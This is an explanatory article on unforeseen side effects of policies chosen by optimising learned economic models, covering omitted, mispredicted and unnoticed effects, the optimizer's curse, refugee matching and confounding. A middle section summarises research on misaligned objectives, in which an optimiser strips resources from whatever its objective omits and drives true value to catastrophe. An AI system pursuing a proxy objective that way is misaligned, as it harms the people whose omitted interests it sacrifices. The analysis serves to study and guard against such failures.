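# Unforeseen side effects of economic interventions recommended by learned models

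## How a learned model of an economy produces a recommendation

Economists have fitted models to data on whole economies since the 1930s, when Jan Tinbergen built the first one, for the Netherlands. Later models had hundreds and sometimes thousands of equations, with coefficients estimated from past statistics. Machine learning researchers have recently begun to replace some of those equations with neural networks. Both kinds are learned models because the relations between their variables come from data, through estimation or training.

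People use such models to choose policies as well as to forecast. Someone specifies which outcomes they want to increase or reduce, and a computer tries out policies in the model until it finds the one with the best predicted result. That policy may also change things that nobody asked about. For example, a fuel tax that reduces traffic also takes money from people who have to drive because they have no bus service. Economic advice has always carried this risk, but with a learned model, a computer can compare millions of policies across hundreds of variables, while the people who receive the recommendation can check only a few of those figures.

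### From data to recommendation

In this example, a city council wants to shorten commutes. It can set a fuel tax, a bus fare and a subsidy to builders for each new flat, and these variables are its levers. The council is the operator, meaning the person or institution that receives the recommendation and decides whether to act on it. The city and its figures are fictitious.

The work begins with data. The city's analysts gather thirty years of monthly records on the tax, the fare, the subsidy, commuting times, rents and the bus company's accounts. Then they fit a model, which means that they choose its coefficients so that its output matches the records as closely as possible. Suppose they arrive at this equation for the average commute in minutes:

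commute = 36 − 0.1 × tax + 2 × fare − 0.05 × subsidy

The tax is in cents per litre, the fare in euros and the subsidy in thousands of euros per flat. Each extra cent of tax takes six seconds off the average commute, and each extra euro on the fare adds two minutes because riders go back to their cars. With today's tax of 10 cents, fare of €2 and no subsidy, the equation gives 36 − 1 + 4 − 0 = 39 minutes. Other equations cover rents, ridership and other outcomes. A fuller model would also carry each month's results forward into the next. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li et al., 2026) gives the general form as *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *u*ₜ), where *s*ₜ is the present state of the economy, *u*ₜ is the intervention and *T* is the rule that predicts the next state from them.

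Next, the council states its objective, the quantity that the computer should raise or lower. Economists often write the objective as a loss function, a single number to minimise, which can combine several concerns by weighting each one. This council only wants to reduce the number of minutes.

The analysts then run an optimiser, a procedure that searches the lever settings for the best predicted objective. If the tax runs from 0 to 40 cents in steps of 10, the fare from nothing to €2 in steps of 50 cents, and the subsidy from nothing to €40,000 in steps of €10,000, each lever has five settings, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. The optimiser calculates the predicted commute for each combination and keeps the one with the shortest: a 40-cent tax, free buses and a subsidy of €40,000 a flat, for a commute of 36 − 4 + 0 − 2 = 30 minutes. The analysts give the council these three settings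 and a predicted saving of nine minutes.

In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) followed the same steps with US data. They trained neural networks on a household survey from 2014 to 2018 to predict how a household's spending and working hours respond when its circumstances change. For firms, banks and the government, they used equations from economic theory. They then searched for parameters that made the simulated economy roughly track the real one from 2015 to 2019. This search cut the model's error by 45.1% on the simulated paths used to guide it, but by only 16.8% in the years 2020 to 2025. When started from 2014, the model also missed the slump of 2020. In the last step, a large language model searched for a policy by proposing tax or pension settings, running them through the simulated economy and picking one.

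The recommended taxes depended a good deal on the objective. With the same simulated economy and the same policy levers, the language model generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes when the researchers asked for higher GDP, and higher and more progressive ones when they asked for higher social welfare.

### Three kinds of unforeseen effect

A side effect is a change that an intervention causes in something people care about other than the stated objective. Some side effects are welcome, such as cleaner air in the city with the fuel tax. Unwelcome ones can surprise the council in three ways.

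An omitted effect falls on something that is missing from the objective or from the model. In the city's outer districts, home-care workers drive between clients at hours when no bus runs. A worker who burns 100 litres a month will pay €30 a month more under the new tax. The objective includes only minutes, so this loss had no weight when the computer ranked the 125 plans. The analysts also collected no data on pay by occupation, so the model has no variable that could show the loss. If the model had included pay, the council could have checked for the loss even though pay was not in the objective. Mi and colleagues could make this kind of check in their welfare experiment, because GDP was a variable in their model, though not part of the objective. They reported that the policy the language model chose with the help of the simulation raised final-year welfare by 34.40% and lowered GDP by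 11.11%, relative to the policy it chose without simulating. These percentages are simulated results, not measurements of the United States economy.

A mispredicted effect is a change in a variable that the model includes but forecasts wrongly. The city has never paid builders more than €20,000 a flat, and when it paid that much, they had idle crews. From this history, the rent equation forecasts that a €40,000 subsidy will lower rents by 5%. Instead, builders bid against each other for the same crews and plots, costs go up, and rents rise by 3%. The council had checked the rent forecast and found it reassuring. The model can also mispredict the objective itself, in which case the nine-minute gain does not occur.

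Forecasts with this fault are hard to identify beforehand. Mi and colleagues simulated an early surge of government borrowing in their own model and in an older one, from 1999, that follows people through work and retirement. Output rose by 0.098% in their model and fell by 0.489% in the older one. No government has tried this in the real economy under the same conditions, and the researchers concede that the comparison cannot establish which model is correct.

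An unnoticed effect is one that the model forecasts correctly but the operator does not see or understand. For example, a model might correctly forecast that free buses will drain the bus company's repair fund by the fourth year. The council misses this forecast because it is in row 212 of a 300-row table, and the council reads only the row for commuting time.

Strictly, the repair fund is also an omitted effect, because the objective left it out. The separate name is still useful because the remedy is different. Someone only has to read row 212 and understand what it means, whereas addressing the carers' loss requires new data, and correcting the rent forecast requires a better model or a trial on a few streets first.

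### What more levers change

An official could read the 125 plans in an afternoon. But governments have many more than three levers, and each one multiplies the number of combinations. Ten levers with five settings each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one minute per forecast, an official would need about 163,000 hours to read them all, or around ninety years of full-time work. A computer that takes a hundredth of a second per forecast would finish in 27 hours. With twenty levers, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations, and the same computer would take roughly 30,000 years.

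Economists and computer scientists call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains that it limits exact methods to problems that are small or that researchers can shrink. Reinforcement learning, which trains a decision rule by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, can handle larger problems because it works from a sample of situations. Unlike exact methods, it doesn't guarantee that the rule it finds is the best one.

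Past data also cover a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of levers grows. Even if a government had changed some lever every month, thirty years of monthly records would cover at most 360 of the 9.8 million combinations, or about one in 27,000, so the model has to estimate the rest.

Some of that filling-in is fairly safe because it lies between settings the city has already tried. Suppose the records cover three of the five settings of each lever. With three levers, 27 of the 125 combinations (22%) use only settings the city has tried. With ten levers, only 59,049 of the 9,765,625 combinations (0.6%) do. Every other combination has at least one lever at an untried setting. In the small example, the city had tried taxes up to 20 cents, fares down to €1 and subsidies up to €20,000, so the winning plan lies outside past experience on all three levers. The plan uses extreme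 settings because, in an equation where each lever helps or hurts at a constant rate, the best setting for every lever is always at one end of its range.

With the city's equation, the analysts can explain the winning combination in one sentence per lever, because each lever's effect is independent of the others. But suppose free buses shorten commutes only when the fuel tax is high and the new flats are along the bus lines. The analysts then can't explain each lever separately. Ten levers form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a neural network's prediction can depend slightly on every one of these, as well as on larger groups. A full explanation of why one combination beats the runner-up by four seconds may be no shorter than the calculation itself.

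### Opaque models, opaque searches and opaque recommendations

Critics often call systems of this sort black boxes, without saying which part they cannot see into.

A model is opaque when nobody can follow how its inputs lead to its forecasts. A large neural network is usually opaque in this sense, unlike the city's equation. In *Reinforcement Learning for Economic Policy*, Tilbury (2022) reviews a related complaint about agent-based models, which simulate individual households and firms. Many economists who use such a model would probably not know how its code represents the world. Tilbury borrows the term "explanatory opacity" for this problem, and judges that replacing fixed behavioural rules with simulated people who learn does not solve it.

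The search can also be opaque, meaning that nobody can tell why the optimiser stopped where it did or whether it missed something better. Evaluating a complete list of 125 plans removes this doubt, but reinforcement learning does not. Rawat writes that its algorithms "can converge to suboptimal policies without diagnostic indication", and their results vary with the starting point. Tilbury reports a similar concern from the economists Blake LeBaron and Peter Winker that repeated runs of an agent-based simulation can lead to significantly different policy advice even when the model has hardly changed. An operator who receives the result of a single run can't tell whether another run would give different advice, so asking for ten runs would be a simple precaution.

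Finally, the recommendation may be opaque, meaning that the operator cannot understand the policy or the case for it. This can happen even when the model consists of readable equations and the computer has checked every combination of ten policy levers, if the best combination depends on dozens of interactions among them. Conversely, a neural network that nobody can follow may produce a simple recommendation, such as raising the fare by 50 cents, that any councillor can understand and debate.

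An economist who can read the rent equation may object that it leaves out a shortage of builders, and so catch a mispredicted side effect before the council acts. That objection is much harder to raise if the model is opaque, however simple its advice. If the recommendation itself is too complicated for anyone to think through its consequences, side effects are more likely to go unnoticed.

### Who uses such systems in late 2026

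Central banks routinely use machine learning, mostly to measure and predict. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, surveyed these uses for the G20's finance ministers in *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025). They include finding errors in derivatives data, estimating current GDP before the official figures appear, and sorting social-media messages to gauge how much inflation people expect. Sirello and Tissot's *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking* describes central banks as increasingly exploring and deploying text-generating systems, including for economic and monetary analysis. Such measurements and estimates inform interest-rate decisions, but producing them does not involve a search over the levers. Two established practices are closer to the city's procedure. Federal Reserve staff run estimated models of the US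 economy to compare interest-rate paths, and landlords use software that recommends rents.

Models that would let a government search over policies for a whole economy are still at the research stage. The AI Economist, for instance, learned its tax schedules inside a simulated economy. Han and colleagues want officials to use such models to test policies before adopting them. They surveyed the literature and placed most existing work on the lower levels of their six-level scale, and they found few systems with validated economic mechanisms or a lasting connection to real data. A team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore is training a model on the transactions of more than one million users of a South Korean budgeting app to predict what households do with cash handouts. According to The Straits Times' *NTU team’s AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI*, the team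 still has to check the predictions against spending before and after South Korea's 2025 handouts. Mulgan (2026), in *Knowledge Twins*, only proposes tools that would combine data, evidence and foresight to inform government decisions.

A few governments, or their advisers, say that the government has gone beyond research. Dubai's finance department announced in August 2026 that it was using AI and "digital twins", simulated copies of a real system, to test options for its 2027–2029 plan. The announcement, in WAM's *Dubai Finance develops 2027–2029 Strategic Plan* (2026), does not describe a model of the emirate's economy or a decision based on one.

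The nearest case is Policy Priority Inference, a budgeting model that simulates a central government dividing money among agencies whose officials have their own goals, and traces the effects on the United Nations' development indicators. Guerrero and Castaneda (2023), who developed the model, report in *Government Expenditure and Sustainable Development Prioritization* that they have used it with governments including those of Colombia and Mexico, and that it has in some cases become part of planning. In one study they asked whether Mexico's formula for sharing federal money among its 32 states was the best one for reducing poverty, and found that the best division depended heavily on which goal the government put first. Another result was that extra spending on good governance may, as a side effect, contribute to more corruption in less developed countries. A paper in the World Bank's reproducibility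 archive applies the same model to Mexican programmes for human capital. Guerrero and Castaneda do not name a budget line or a transfer that a government changed because of the model. The model also covers only public spending and development indicators, not a whole economy.

A brief search found no documented case of a government acting on a specific recommendation from a machine-learned model of a whole economy, though an unpublished case may exist. For now, evidence on side effects has to come from theory, simulations, and interventions that partly resemble those such a model might recommend.

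## What optimisation theory says about omitted variables and prediction errors

Optimisation theory explains omitted and mispredicted effects separately. An outcome left out of the objective gets worse because the optimiser can improve the objective by taking resources away from that outcome. Prediction errors matter because overestimating a policy's benefits can be enough to make its forecast the best.

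### How an omitted variable loses out

Suppose a government divides 12 units of money among three services, *a*, *b* and *c*. Their true value to the public is ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*, where the logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. Nobody measures *c*, so the objective is only ln *a* + ln *b*. An optimiser that starts from (2, 2, 8) and moves money step by step might pass through these points:

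| *a* | *b* | *c* | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |

The objective rises at every step. True value also rises at first, because *c* began with more money than it needed. True value peaks at (4, 4, 4) and falls below its starting level once *c* has less than about 1.07 units. An operator who reviewed the programme at the peak would find that the objective had doubled and the public was better off. Early gains therefore do not show that further optimisation is safe. The last step in the table raises the objective by 0.14 and reduces true value by 1.47.

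Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that this pattern is general under certain conditions. In their model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, and their utility rises continuously with each one. A limited resource restricts which combinations are possible, and increasing any attribute uses some of it, as each service uses some of the 12 units. Each attribute has a minimum value. The objective rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. The optimiser moves through possible states until the objective reaches, or comes arbitrarily close to, its highest possible value.

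Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If *c* were still above its floor, the optimiser could cut it slightly, spend the money on *a* and get a higher objective, so the process would not have settled. This result depends on the shared constraint. If *c* had its own budget that could not be spent on *a* or *b*, cutting *c* would not raise the objective.

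Ending at the floor may be harmless if the floor is high enough. The main theorem gives a condition under which a low enough floor guarantees harm. For every level of utility *u*, however low, the states that are both possible and at least as good as *u* must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. If the condition holds, then for any *u*, any incomplete objective of this kind and any attribute it omits, some floor is low enough that full optimisation ends with utility at *u* or below. The theorem also shows that without the condition, this guarantee fails. The choice of search algorithm makes no difference.

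Economists will recognise one set of assumptions that is enough for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of the constraint it uses. They require the attributes' contributions to add up separately, each sensitivity to shrink towards zero as its attribute grows, and each attribute always to use up at least some minimum amount of the resource. In the budget example the sensitivities are 1/*a*, 1/*b* and 1/*c*. At the start they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.125, so moving money out of *c* is a good trade. At (5.5, 5.5, 1) they are 0.18, 0.18 and 1, and the same move is a bad one. (The example departs from the paper in one detail, since a logarithm has no value at zero. The unlimited fall in value as *c* approaches zero does the work of a very low floor.)

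### Holding omitted variables fixed, or revising the objective

One remedy is to forbid the optimiser to change anything the objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Proposition 2 that any gain in the objective is then an equal gain in utility, provided the objective correctly measures the value of the other attributes given those fixed levels. But this restriction blocks good trades as well as bad ones. With *c* fixed at 8, only 4 units remain for *a* and *b*, and (2, 2) is already the best way to split them, so the government gains nothing and cannot reach a utility of 4.16.

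A minimum is less strict than a freeze. If the law guarantees *c* at least 3 units, the optimiser stops at (4.5, 4.5, 3), with a true value of 4.11. But both rules require someone to know what the objective omits and to predict how each policy would affect it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is difficult when the list of omissions is long and partly unknown, and the same difficulty affects milder rules that penalise side effects instead of forbidding them.

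Another response is to let the operator inspect the world at regular intervals and replace the objective or switch the optimiser off if needed. Without further assumptions, this guarantees very little. An optimiser might destroy a great deal of *c* for a tiny gain in *a* before the first inspection, so the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which reduces omitted attributes only when this allows gains in the others. They show that if the objective contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small enough improvements in the objective also improve true utility. This explains the early gains in the budget example, since *a* and *b* were the most sensitive services at (2, 2, 8). The guarantee no longer holds at (4, 4, 4), where all three sensitivities are equal.

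Combining the two replies gives a stronger result. In each round, the objective covers the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, with the others fixed. In the budget example, the first round fixes *b* at 2 and splits the other 10 units between *a* and *c*, which gives (5, 2, 5), with a value of 3.91. The second round fixes *c* and gives (3.5, 3.5, 5), with a value of 4.11. The third gives (4.25, 3.5, 4.25), with a value of 4.15, and further rounds approach the maximum of 4.16. The proof assumes that utility has diminishing returns and that the constraint is suitably smooth and convex.

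In practice, the harder assumption to meet is that the operator observes *c* at every review and knows how much it matters. Changes must also be slow compared with the reviews. If free buses drain a repair fund only in the fourth year, a council that reviews its objective after twelve months of good commuting figures will find nothing to correct.

### Objectives that include everything but weigh it wrongly

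Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only objectives that ignore some attribute completely. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth criticised this limit in 2026 and suggested studying objectives that respond to every attribute but are simpler than what people really want. Cross and colleagues took up that suggestion and proved a theorem about the Pareto frontier, the set of possible states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the possible states are bounded and some point on the frontier has a true value of *η* or less, there is an objective that rises with every attribute people care about but still brings true value down to *η* or below when an optimiser pursues it far enough. If the frontier has no such point, no such objective exists.

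In the budget example, every way of spending all 12 units is on the frontier, including (5.9, 5.9, 0.2). Suppose the government now measures *c* and adds it to the objective, but with the wrong weight. When an objective adds up weighted logarithms, the optimiser divides the money in proportion to the weights, so weights of 5.5, 5.5 and 1 lead to (5.5, 5.5, 1). The public is then worse off than at the start, although the objective omits nothing. The error has to be fairly large to do this much damage. With weights of 2, 2 and 1, *c* counts for half what it should, and the result is (4.8, 4.8, 2.4), worth 4.01 out of a possible 4.16. So a council that adds drivers' incomes to its objective still has to decide how many euros a minute is worth, though a rough answer may be good enough.

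In the same paper, Cross and colleagues ask how closely an objective must match people's values to rule out the worst outcomes. They call an objective catastrophic if optimising it ever more strongly drives the expected true value to the lowest possible level. In a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect, one wrong score is enough to make an objective catastrophic. Their example is a railway junction with four switch settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. An objective that agrees on the first three but scores the crash at 1.0 is right about 75% of the states, but the optimiser will choose the crash. With millions of states, an objective with this fault could match people's values almost everywhere. The researchers also prove that when the states are continuous, no test based on average agreement can exclude such objectives, because an objective whose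 score spikes at the worst state always passes if the spike is narrow enough.

These results show only that catastrophic objectives can exist. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show how often training would produce one, and they describe the one in their proof as not particularly natural. They recommend limiting how hard a system optimises, for example by having it pick at random from the best few per cent of actions. That would make it less likely to choose a rare action with an extremely high score, but it would not help much if the same omission affected most of the top-scoring actions.

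### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

Choosing the policy with the highest forecast also tends to select an overestimate. Suppose a model evaluates 100 equally good policies, and its forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest forecast is then the one with the largest positive error, and it exceeds the policy's true value by 2.51 on average. The average excess is 1.54 with 10 policies and 3.24 with 1,000. If the city's commuting forecasts had errors of this kind with a standard deviation of two minutes, the highest forecast among 100 equal plans would overstate the time saved by about five minutes on average.

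Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if a model is unbiased, so that its forecasts are right on average for each policy, its forecast for the policy it ranks highest is too high on average. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the highest forecast is at least as high as the highest average forecast. It also relates the effect to overfitting, where a model matches the noise in its training data.

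Real differences between policies weaken the optimizer's curse, because a policy can then be chosen for its true value rather than for a favourable error. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three policies whose value estimates had errors of standard deviation 1. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a mistake in the original simulation. In the corrected results, the chosen policy's estimated value exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 when the three policies are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are one unit apart, and 0.07 when they are three units apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for the one-unit case, so the excess shrinks more slowly than that paper suggested.

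If all the policies are equally good, choosing the one with the luckiest forecast is no worse than choosing any other. Harm arises when the operator gives something up for the predicted gain. A council might accept higher costs for drivers to cut the average commute by nine minutes, but not to cut it by four.

Errors are rarely independent, and correlation reduces this kind of overrating. Suppose every pair of forecasts has errors with correlation *ρ*. Each error then has a part that all policies share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every forecast by the same amount, so it can't affect which policy ranks first, and the average excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *ρ*). For 100 policies, it falls from 2.51 to 1.77 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.25 at 0.99. Forecasts from the same equation often have highly correlated errors. For example, the forecasts for all the city's plans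 with a 40-cent fuel tax depend on the same estimated tax effect.

That is only partly reassuring, because the operator also chooses whether to act at all. Suppose the new policies share one forecast error with standard deviation 1, the forecast for leaving things alone has no error, and none of the policies would actually change the outcome. The operator acts only when the shared error is positive, which is half the time, and the forecast is then too high by 0.80 on average. Comparing 100 policies with one another would not reveal the error, because they all share it.

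### Recommendations outside the data

So far we have assumed that every forecast is equally reliable, but forecasts are less certain for untried settings such as the city's 40-cent fuel tax. Suppose past taxes averaged 10 cents with a standard deviation of 5 cents. In a simple linear regression, the fitted line is √(1 + *d*²) times as uncertain *d* standard deviations from the average as it is at the average. A tax of 40 cents is six standard deviations away, so the line is about six times as uncertain there as at the average, even if the true relation is still linear.

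An optimiser that compares only the central forecasts is likely to choose these uncertain policies. Suppose that fifty well-studied policies have forecast errors with a standard deviation of 1, fifty poorly studied ones have errors with a standard deviation of 3, and all of them have a true value of zero. The highest forecast then averages 2.25 in the first group and 6.75 in the second, so the optimiser nearly always chooses a poorly studied policy.

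More data will not help if the model has the wrong shape. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give an example in which a lever can be set from 0 to 1, and its true benefit rises in a straight line to a peak, then drops to zero at 1. Suppose the benefit peaks at 10 when the lever is at 0.99, and a straight line through the origin is fitted to unlimited data spread evenly over all settings. The line's root mean squared error is only about 0.58. Yet the optimiser chooses 1, where the line predicts a benefit of 9.95 and the true benefit is zero. A second fit to separate data would give the same line and seem to confirm the forecast.

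A more flexible model can fail in a different way. Suppose nearly all past refugees went to city B, and schooling raises employment by the same amount in every city. The data then give little evidence of whether schooling helps everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, a method that penalises large coefficients, attributes half of schooling's effect to a benefit shared by all cities and half to an effect found only in B. Its forecasts remain accurate for people in B, who are nearly everyone, but it wrongly implies that refugees with below-average schooling would do better in city A. An optimiser sends them there and reports a gain that does not exist. A model trained on fresh data would divide the effect the same way.

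Bastani and colleagues then built a synthetic refugee-matching problem in which no assignment could raise expected employment. The usual method, which evaluates the chosen assignment with a predictive model, estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching used this method and claimed gains of 22% to 75%. The practice is also common outside refugee matching. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement, 53 evaluated the decision with a model, and 35 of those used the same model to optimise and to evaluate.

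Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), who developed the matching method, replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* with an evaluation that did not depend on a predictive model. They looked for refugees whom a US agency had happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them. They weighted each one by the inverse of the chance of that placement, so a person sent to a place that receives 2% of refugees counts fifty times. On the data from the original study, where 33.7% of refugees had found work, the estimated gain was 13.2 percentage points with the predictive model and 14.2 with the weighting method. On newer data, the estimates were 8.4 and 4.3. They found no evidence that the curse had inflated the published gains, and suggested that their models had understated the differences between places and therefore the benefit of a good match.

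However, the weighted estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of −0.4 to 28.8 points in the first case and −7.0 to 15.7 points in the second. Some other methods and set-ups gave narrower intervals that excluded zero. Bastani and colleagues showed that an accurate model can predict a large gain where there is none, but the evidence in the reply makes it less likely that this happened with the real US data.

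### Shrinkage and pessimism

Smith and Winkler propose correcting for the curse by pulling every forecast towards what the analysts would have expected before seeing it. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes this remedy as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Suppose the analysts believe beforehand that policies of this type save zero minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If this prior belief and the forecast error are both normally distributed, the best estimate is the forecast multiplied by the prior variance and divided by the sum of the prior and error variances.

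A familiar policy with a forecast saving of 5 minutes and an error of standard deviation 1 has an adjusted estimate of 5 × 9/(9 + 1) = 4.5 minutes. An untried policy with a forecast saving of 9 minutes and an error of standard deviation 4 drops to 9 × 9/(9 + 16) = 3.2 minutes, so the familiar policy now ranks first. If both forecasts had the same error, shrinkage would lower the estimated savings without changing their order.

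If the prior and error sizes are correct, the adjusted estimate of the winner is right on average, however many policies the optimiser has searched, but with a poor prior it may not be. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian estimates are arguably especially sensitive to the prior when the same experiments both select a treatment and measure its effect. Their method, designed for large-scale online experiments at Meta, adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity. A company can estimate a prior from thousands of past experiments, but a government considering its first large subsidy for builders has much less evidence to use. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best method for estimating the winner's value need not be the best for limiting regret, the value lost by failing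 to choose the best option.

Pessimistic scoring is a blunter method for offline optimisation, where analysts must choose a policy using a fixed record and cannot try anything new. Rawat covers this "pessimism principle" in his survey's chapter on offline reinforcement learning. One version, which Bastani and colleagues mention among several, ranks policies by a cautious lower estimate of the improvement instead of the central forecast. Another penalises policies for differing from past practice. If the city subtracts two standard deviations from each forecast, the familiar policy scores 5 − 2 = 3 and the untried one scores 9 − 8 = 1. If it subtracts only one, the untried policy scores higher, by 5 to 4. Analysts cannot determine from the data how cautious to be, and a very cautious operator will keep rejecting untried policies that would have worked.

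Pessimism also depends on the estimated uncertainty reflecting the real error. In the straight-line example, unlimited data make the sampling error zero, and the records cover the setting of 1 as well as any other, so neither version of pessimism would reject the bad recommendation. Comparing forecasts with past outcomes close to the recommended setting would expose the mistake, if there are any such outcomes. Neither shrinkage nor pessimism protects an omitted variable. In the budget example, the optimiser would still strip *c* even if the forecasts of *a* and *b* were exact.

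### When an imperfect objective still does well

Every real objective is incomplete, yet many systems have optimised one without disaster. The theory suggests several reasons. The objective may cover what matters most at present, or the optimiser may stop after a modest change. The omitted variables may have their own budgets or legal minimums. They may also improve along with the objective, as air quality does when a fuel tax reduces traffic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem rules out such joint improvement in the long run, because under a binding constraint more of one thing eventually means less of another, but an economy may be far from that limit.

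*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swiss test of a narrow objective. The trial covered 2,000 refugee cases, each a family or an individual, that the migration authority placed between 2020 and 2023. For half of them, an algorithm recommended cantons to maximise predicted employment over three years, subject to quotas. For the rest, the computer drew cantons at random under the same quotas. Placement officers did not know which recommendations came from the algorithm, and they followed 97% of recommendations overall. The control group worked in 22.3% of months, and the algorithm's recommendations raised this share by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33).

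The quotas acted much like the rule of holding omitted variables fixed. They set how many refugees each canton received and kept several nationalities in balance, so the algorithm could raise employment only by matching people to places better, not by sending everyone to the strongest labour markets. This limited the possible gain but protected two things that the authority cared about and the objective left out. The trial's planned outcomes were employment, emigration and moves between cantons, so the trial is good evidence that the objective improved but weaker evidence that nothing else got worse.

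Prediction errors reduced the benefit. The first models were trained on pre-pandemic labour market data and predicted gains for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021 as well as for later arrivals. For those two years, the measured effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and among the cantons that the algorithm ranked highly, employment was hardly any higher in those ranked better. For refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, the ranking matched real outcomes more closely and the gain was 3.9 points. The objective and quotas stayed the same throughout, but the authority retrained the models about every three months, and the labour market became more like the one in the original training data.

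## What policy-evaluation theory says about responses to an intervention

Optimisation theory mostly treats the economy as fixed while the optimiser searches. Policy evaluation, the branch of economics that estimates what an intervention would change, also has to account for why governments chose their past policies and how people would respond to a new one. A model can forecast well without getting either right, because its forecasts only have to hold under the policies governments already follow.

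### Confounding and the price puzzle

Suppose that inflation next year would be 2% without any shocks or rate rises, and that each point a central bank adds to its interest rate lowers that inflation by half a point. The bank learns of coming shocks, such as a rise in oil prices, before they appear in statistics. It raises the rate by one point for each point of extra inflation it expects from a shock. A 2-point shock leads to a 2-point rate rise, and inflation is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3%. A 4-point shock leads to a 4-point rise, and inflation is 2 + 4 − 2 = 4%.

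An analyst who has data only on the rate and on inflation will find that they fit this line exactly:

inflation = 2 + 0.5 × rate rise

The line forecasts perfectly as long as the bank keeps its habit. But an optimiser that used it to lower inflation by one point would recommend cutting the rate by two points, which would raise inflation by one point. Statisticians call this problem confounding. Something missing from the model, here the shock, affects both the lever and the outcome.

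If the bank responded twice as strongly, it would cancel every shock. Inflation would always be 2%, whatever the interest rate, and the analyst would conclude that the rate has no effect. Leeper, Sims and Zha (1996) found that much of the variation in actual monetary policy is a systematic reaction to the state of the economy. They note that good policy should be systematic in this way, but that this is also why it is so hard to learn the effects of policy from past data.

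The same pattern appears in US data. *Understanding the Price Puzzle* (Balke and Emery, 1994) compared the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve steers, with average inflation over the following two years. The table shows how many percentage points of extra annual inflation accompanied each additional percentage point on the rate.

| Period | Simple comparison | Allowing for a time trend |
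|---|---|---|
| 1960–1993 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 1960–1979 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 1982–1993 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Economists call this the price puzzle, because theory predicts that a higher rate will lower inflation. Much of the 0.75 comes from both series drifting upwards in the 1960s and 1970s, but a statistically significant link remains after the trend is removed. The figures for 1982–1993 are indistinguishable from zero.

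A more careful method, vector autoregression, produced the same puzzle. It forecasts each of several variables from past values of all of them, and economists treat the part of a rate change that it cannot explain as an independent policy action. In Balke and Emery's version for 1960–1993, prices still rose after an unexplained rate increase. They report Christopher Sims's 1992 explanation that the Federal Reserve had information about future inflation that was not in the model, and raised rates, but not by enough to stop the inflation. Some of the apparently independent actions were therefore responses to expected inflation.

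Balke and Emery's version of this explanation involves supply shocks, such as a jump in oil prices, which raise prices and reduce output. If the Federal Reserve responds to them with higher rates, rate rises in the data will be followed by higher prices and lower output, even if monetary policy has no effect on output.

If missing information causes the price puzzle, adding that information should remove it. Commodity prices often rise before other prices do, and when Balke and Emery added them, the puzzle disappeared for 1960–1993 as a whole. For 1960–1979 alone, however, prices still stayed above their starting level for nearly three years after a rate rise. Oil prices, stock prices and unit labour costs did not solve the puzzle either. Analysts can therefore include an obvious confounder and still get the wrong sign for the effect of a rate rise on prices in part of their data.

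Confounding causes models to mispredict the effects of interventions. In the central bank example, the model mispredicts the effect on the objective itself, so the operator gets the opposite of what it asked for.

### Learning from logged decisions

Causal methods are used to estimate the effect of a policy lever from records of past decisions, and they require decisions that differ for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a central bank's committee sometimes raises the rate by one point more than usual because its membership has changed. After a 2-point shock, the usual 2-point rise leads to inflation of 3%, and a 3-point rise leads to 2.5%. Comparing the two gives the true effect, which is −0.5 points of inflation per point on the rate, whereas comparing years with different shocks gives +0.5.

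"Off-policy" evaluation estimates the value of one decision rule from data that another rule generated. Rawat explains that when a log contains a sequence of decisions, such an estimate is causal only if two further conditions hold. The first is consistency, which means that each recorded outcome is the one that the recorded actions would produce. The second is sequential exchangeability, which loosely means that, once the analyst accounts for the recorded history, each decision is unrelated to any other cause of the outcome. The bank's log fails the second condition because it omits the early news of shocks. Adding the news would not be enough if the bank always responded to it in the same way, because no two cases would have the same shock but different rates.

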